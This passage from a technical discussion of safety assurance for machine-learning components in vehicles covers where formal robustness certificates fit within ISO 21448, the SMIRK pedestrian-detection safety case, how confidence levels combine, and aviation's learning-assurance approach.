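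The safety case does not contain a rate of hazardous events, and its numerical requirements do not come from one. Borg and colleagues took the 93% requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in experiments that it suited SMIRK. The test results cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because the 202,712 verification images with a pedestrian are not a random sample of any traffic. They come from 1,848 scripted scenarios that cover a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances for three simulated people.

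At system level, the car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. If these scenarios had been randomly sampled from real encounters, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the system fails to brake in at most 11% of cases.

### Where a verification figure fits

A certificate applies to a region that somebody specified beforehand, so it is evidence about known scenarios. It fits most naturally in clause 10 of ISO 21448, which includes the verification of sensing and planning algorithms. There it can support a requirement on a component, for example that a correctly classified sign must keep its label when sensor noise shifts each colour value by up to two steps. Certified accuracy then measures how often the network meets this requirement on test images. The requirement would still need a link to a hazard, such as measurements showing that the camera's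 noise stays within those two steps.

For the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios (clause 10.7), a verified share can limit λₚ when the component has a few bounded inputs and a specification. For example, if a proof covers the whole domain of the controller that keeps its distance from the car ahead, the controller itself contributes nothing to the hazard in any scenario. All the remaining risk comes from the sensors, the brakes and the assumptions behind the stopping-distance formula. For camera networks, the gap between certified and uncertified images is too large for the figure to be useful, as the 10% example shows.

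Certificates contribute least to the estimate for unknown scenarios (clause 11.3). A local certificate covers the area around a specific image, and developers cannot choose an image from a scenario they have not thought of. Randomly drawn road images include some from unknown scenarios, and developers can certify those, but counting the network's errors on the same images gives a tighter limit on the failure rate. The distance controller is a partial exception because its proof covers combinations of gap and speed that no engineer considered. But if black ice doubles the stopping distance and the controller has no input for ice, the scenario remains unknown and hazardous despite the proof.

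A certificate can only be one item of evidence among many in the release decision under clause 12. Burton argues that no category of evidence would typically be convincing alone.

### What an assessor would ask

An assessor given a certificate-based failure rate would probably ask first what the proofs assume. The developer has to list these assumptions, including correct labels throughout each region, a sound verifier and agreement between the verified and the deployed arithmetic, and support each with its own evidence. People can search a random selection of regions for images that don't fit the region's label, a second verifier can repeat the proofs, and for small networks the developer can run every grid point on the vehicle's own hardware. Any remaining doubt adds to the expected failure probability, so with a 1% doubt the developer cannot claim an expected λₚ below 0.01 from proofs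 alone.

To account for dependence between images, the developer should state how many separate encounters they come from and use that number as the sample size. Certificates and error counts from the same test images are not independent evidence either, since the images certified correct are a subset of the correct ones. SMIRK is a good example of independent testing, because engineers from one company verified the network and another company had led its development.

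Traceability means the assessor can follow each number back to a hazard. For SMIRK, a table links most of the requirements on the detector to requirements on the data, but the top-level figure of 93% is not derived from a hazard rate. A developer who starts from an acceptance criterion can divide it by the other factors, as in the example above, to get a limit of 0.0033 for λₚ. The developer must also show which version of the weights each certificate applies to. Retraining invalidates all the certificates, though repeating the proofs takes only computing time and no new driving.

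The developer can claim less confidence in the final figure than in each of its factors. If three factors each have a limit that holds with 95% confidence, the developer can claim only 85% for all three together without further assumptions. Raising each to 98.3% restores 95% overall but requires an error-free sample over a third larger for each factor. If one factor comes from a proof and another from a test, the result mixes a degree of belief with a statistical confidence level, and the developer has to state which kind of claim it is. Conservative Bayesian inference is one consistent way to combine the two.

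These replies are untested. Burton's example is an outline without numbers, so an assessor has no figure to accept or refuse. The SMIRK safety case was evaluated only through workshops and peer review, and SMIRK's developers rule out using the system in a real vehicle. The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* gives some idea of what certification specialists in industry think. In it, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), from companies including Airbus, Renault, Continental and the French railways, list seven main challenges for certifying machine learning, with probabilistic assessment, robustness and verifiability as separate items.

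### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most developed guidance here. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training a network and verifying the result, which it calls learning assurance. Applicants must quantify how well the network generalizes, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably and robustly throughout the ODD, including under rare combinations of conditions. Neither statistical tests nor formal verification can meet these objectives alone, because no finite test set can establish correctness over a large input space and formal verification works only for small networks or limited regions. Researchers have shown that some learned functions, such as a classifier for runway signs, are compatible with existing aviation processes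 up to assurance level C, the middle of five levels. More critical functions need additional methods, and the hybrids of network and lookup table are one attempt to provide them. These hybrids can be verified against a formal specification because the advisory table already exists, but a camera network in a car has no such table.
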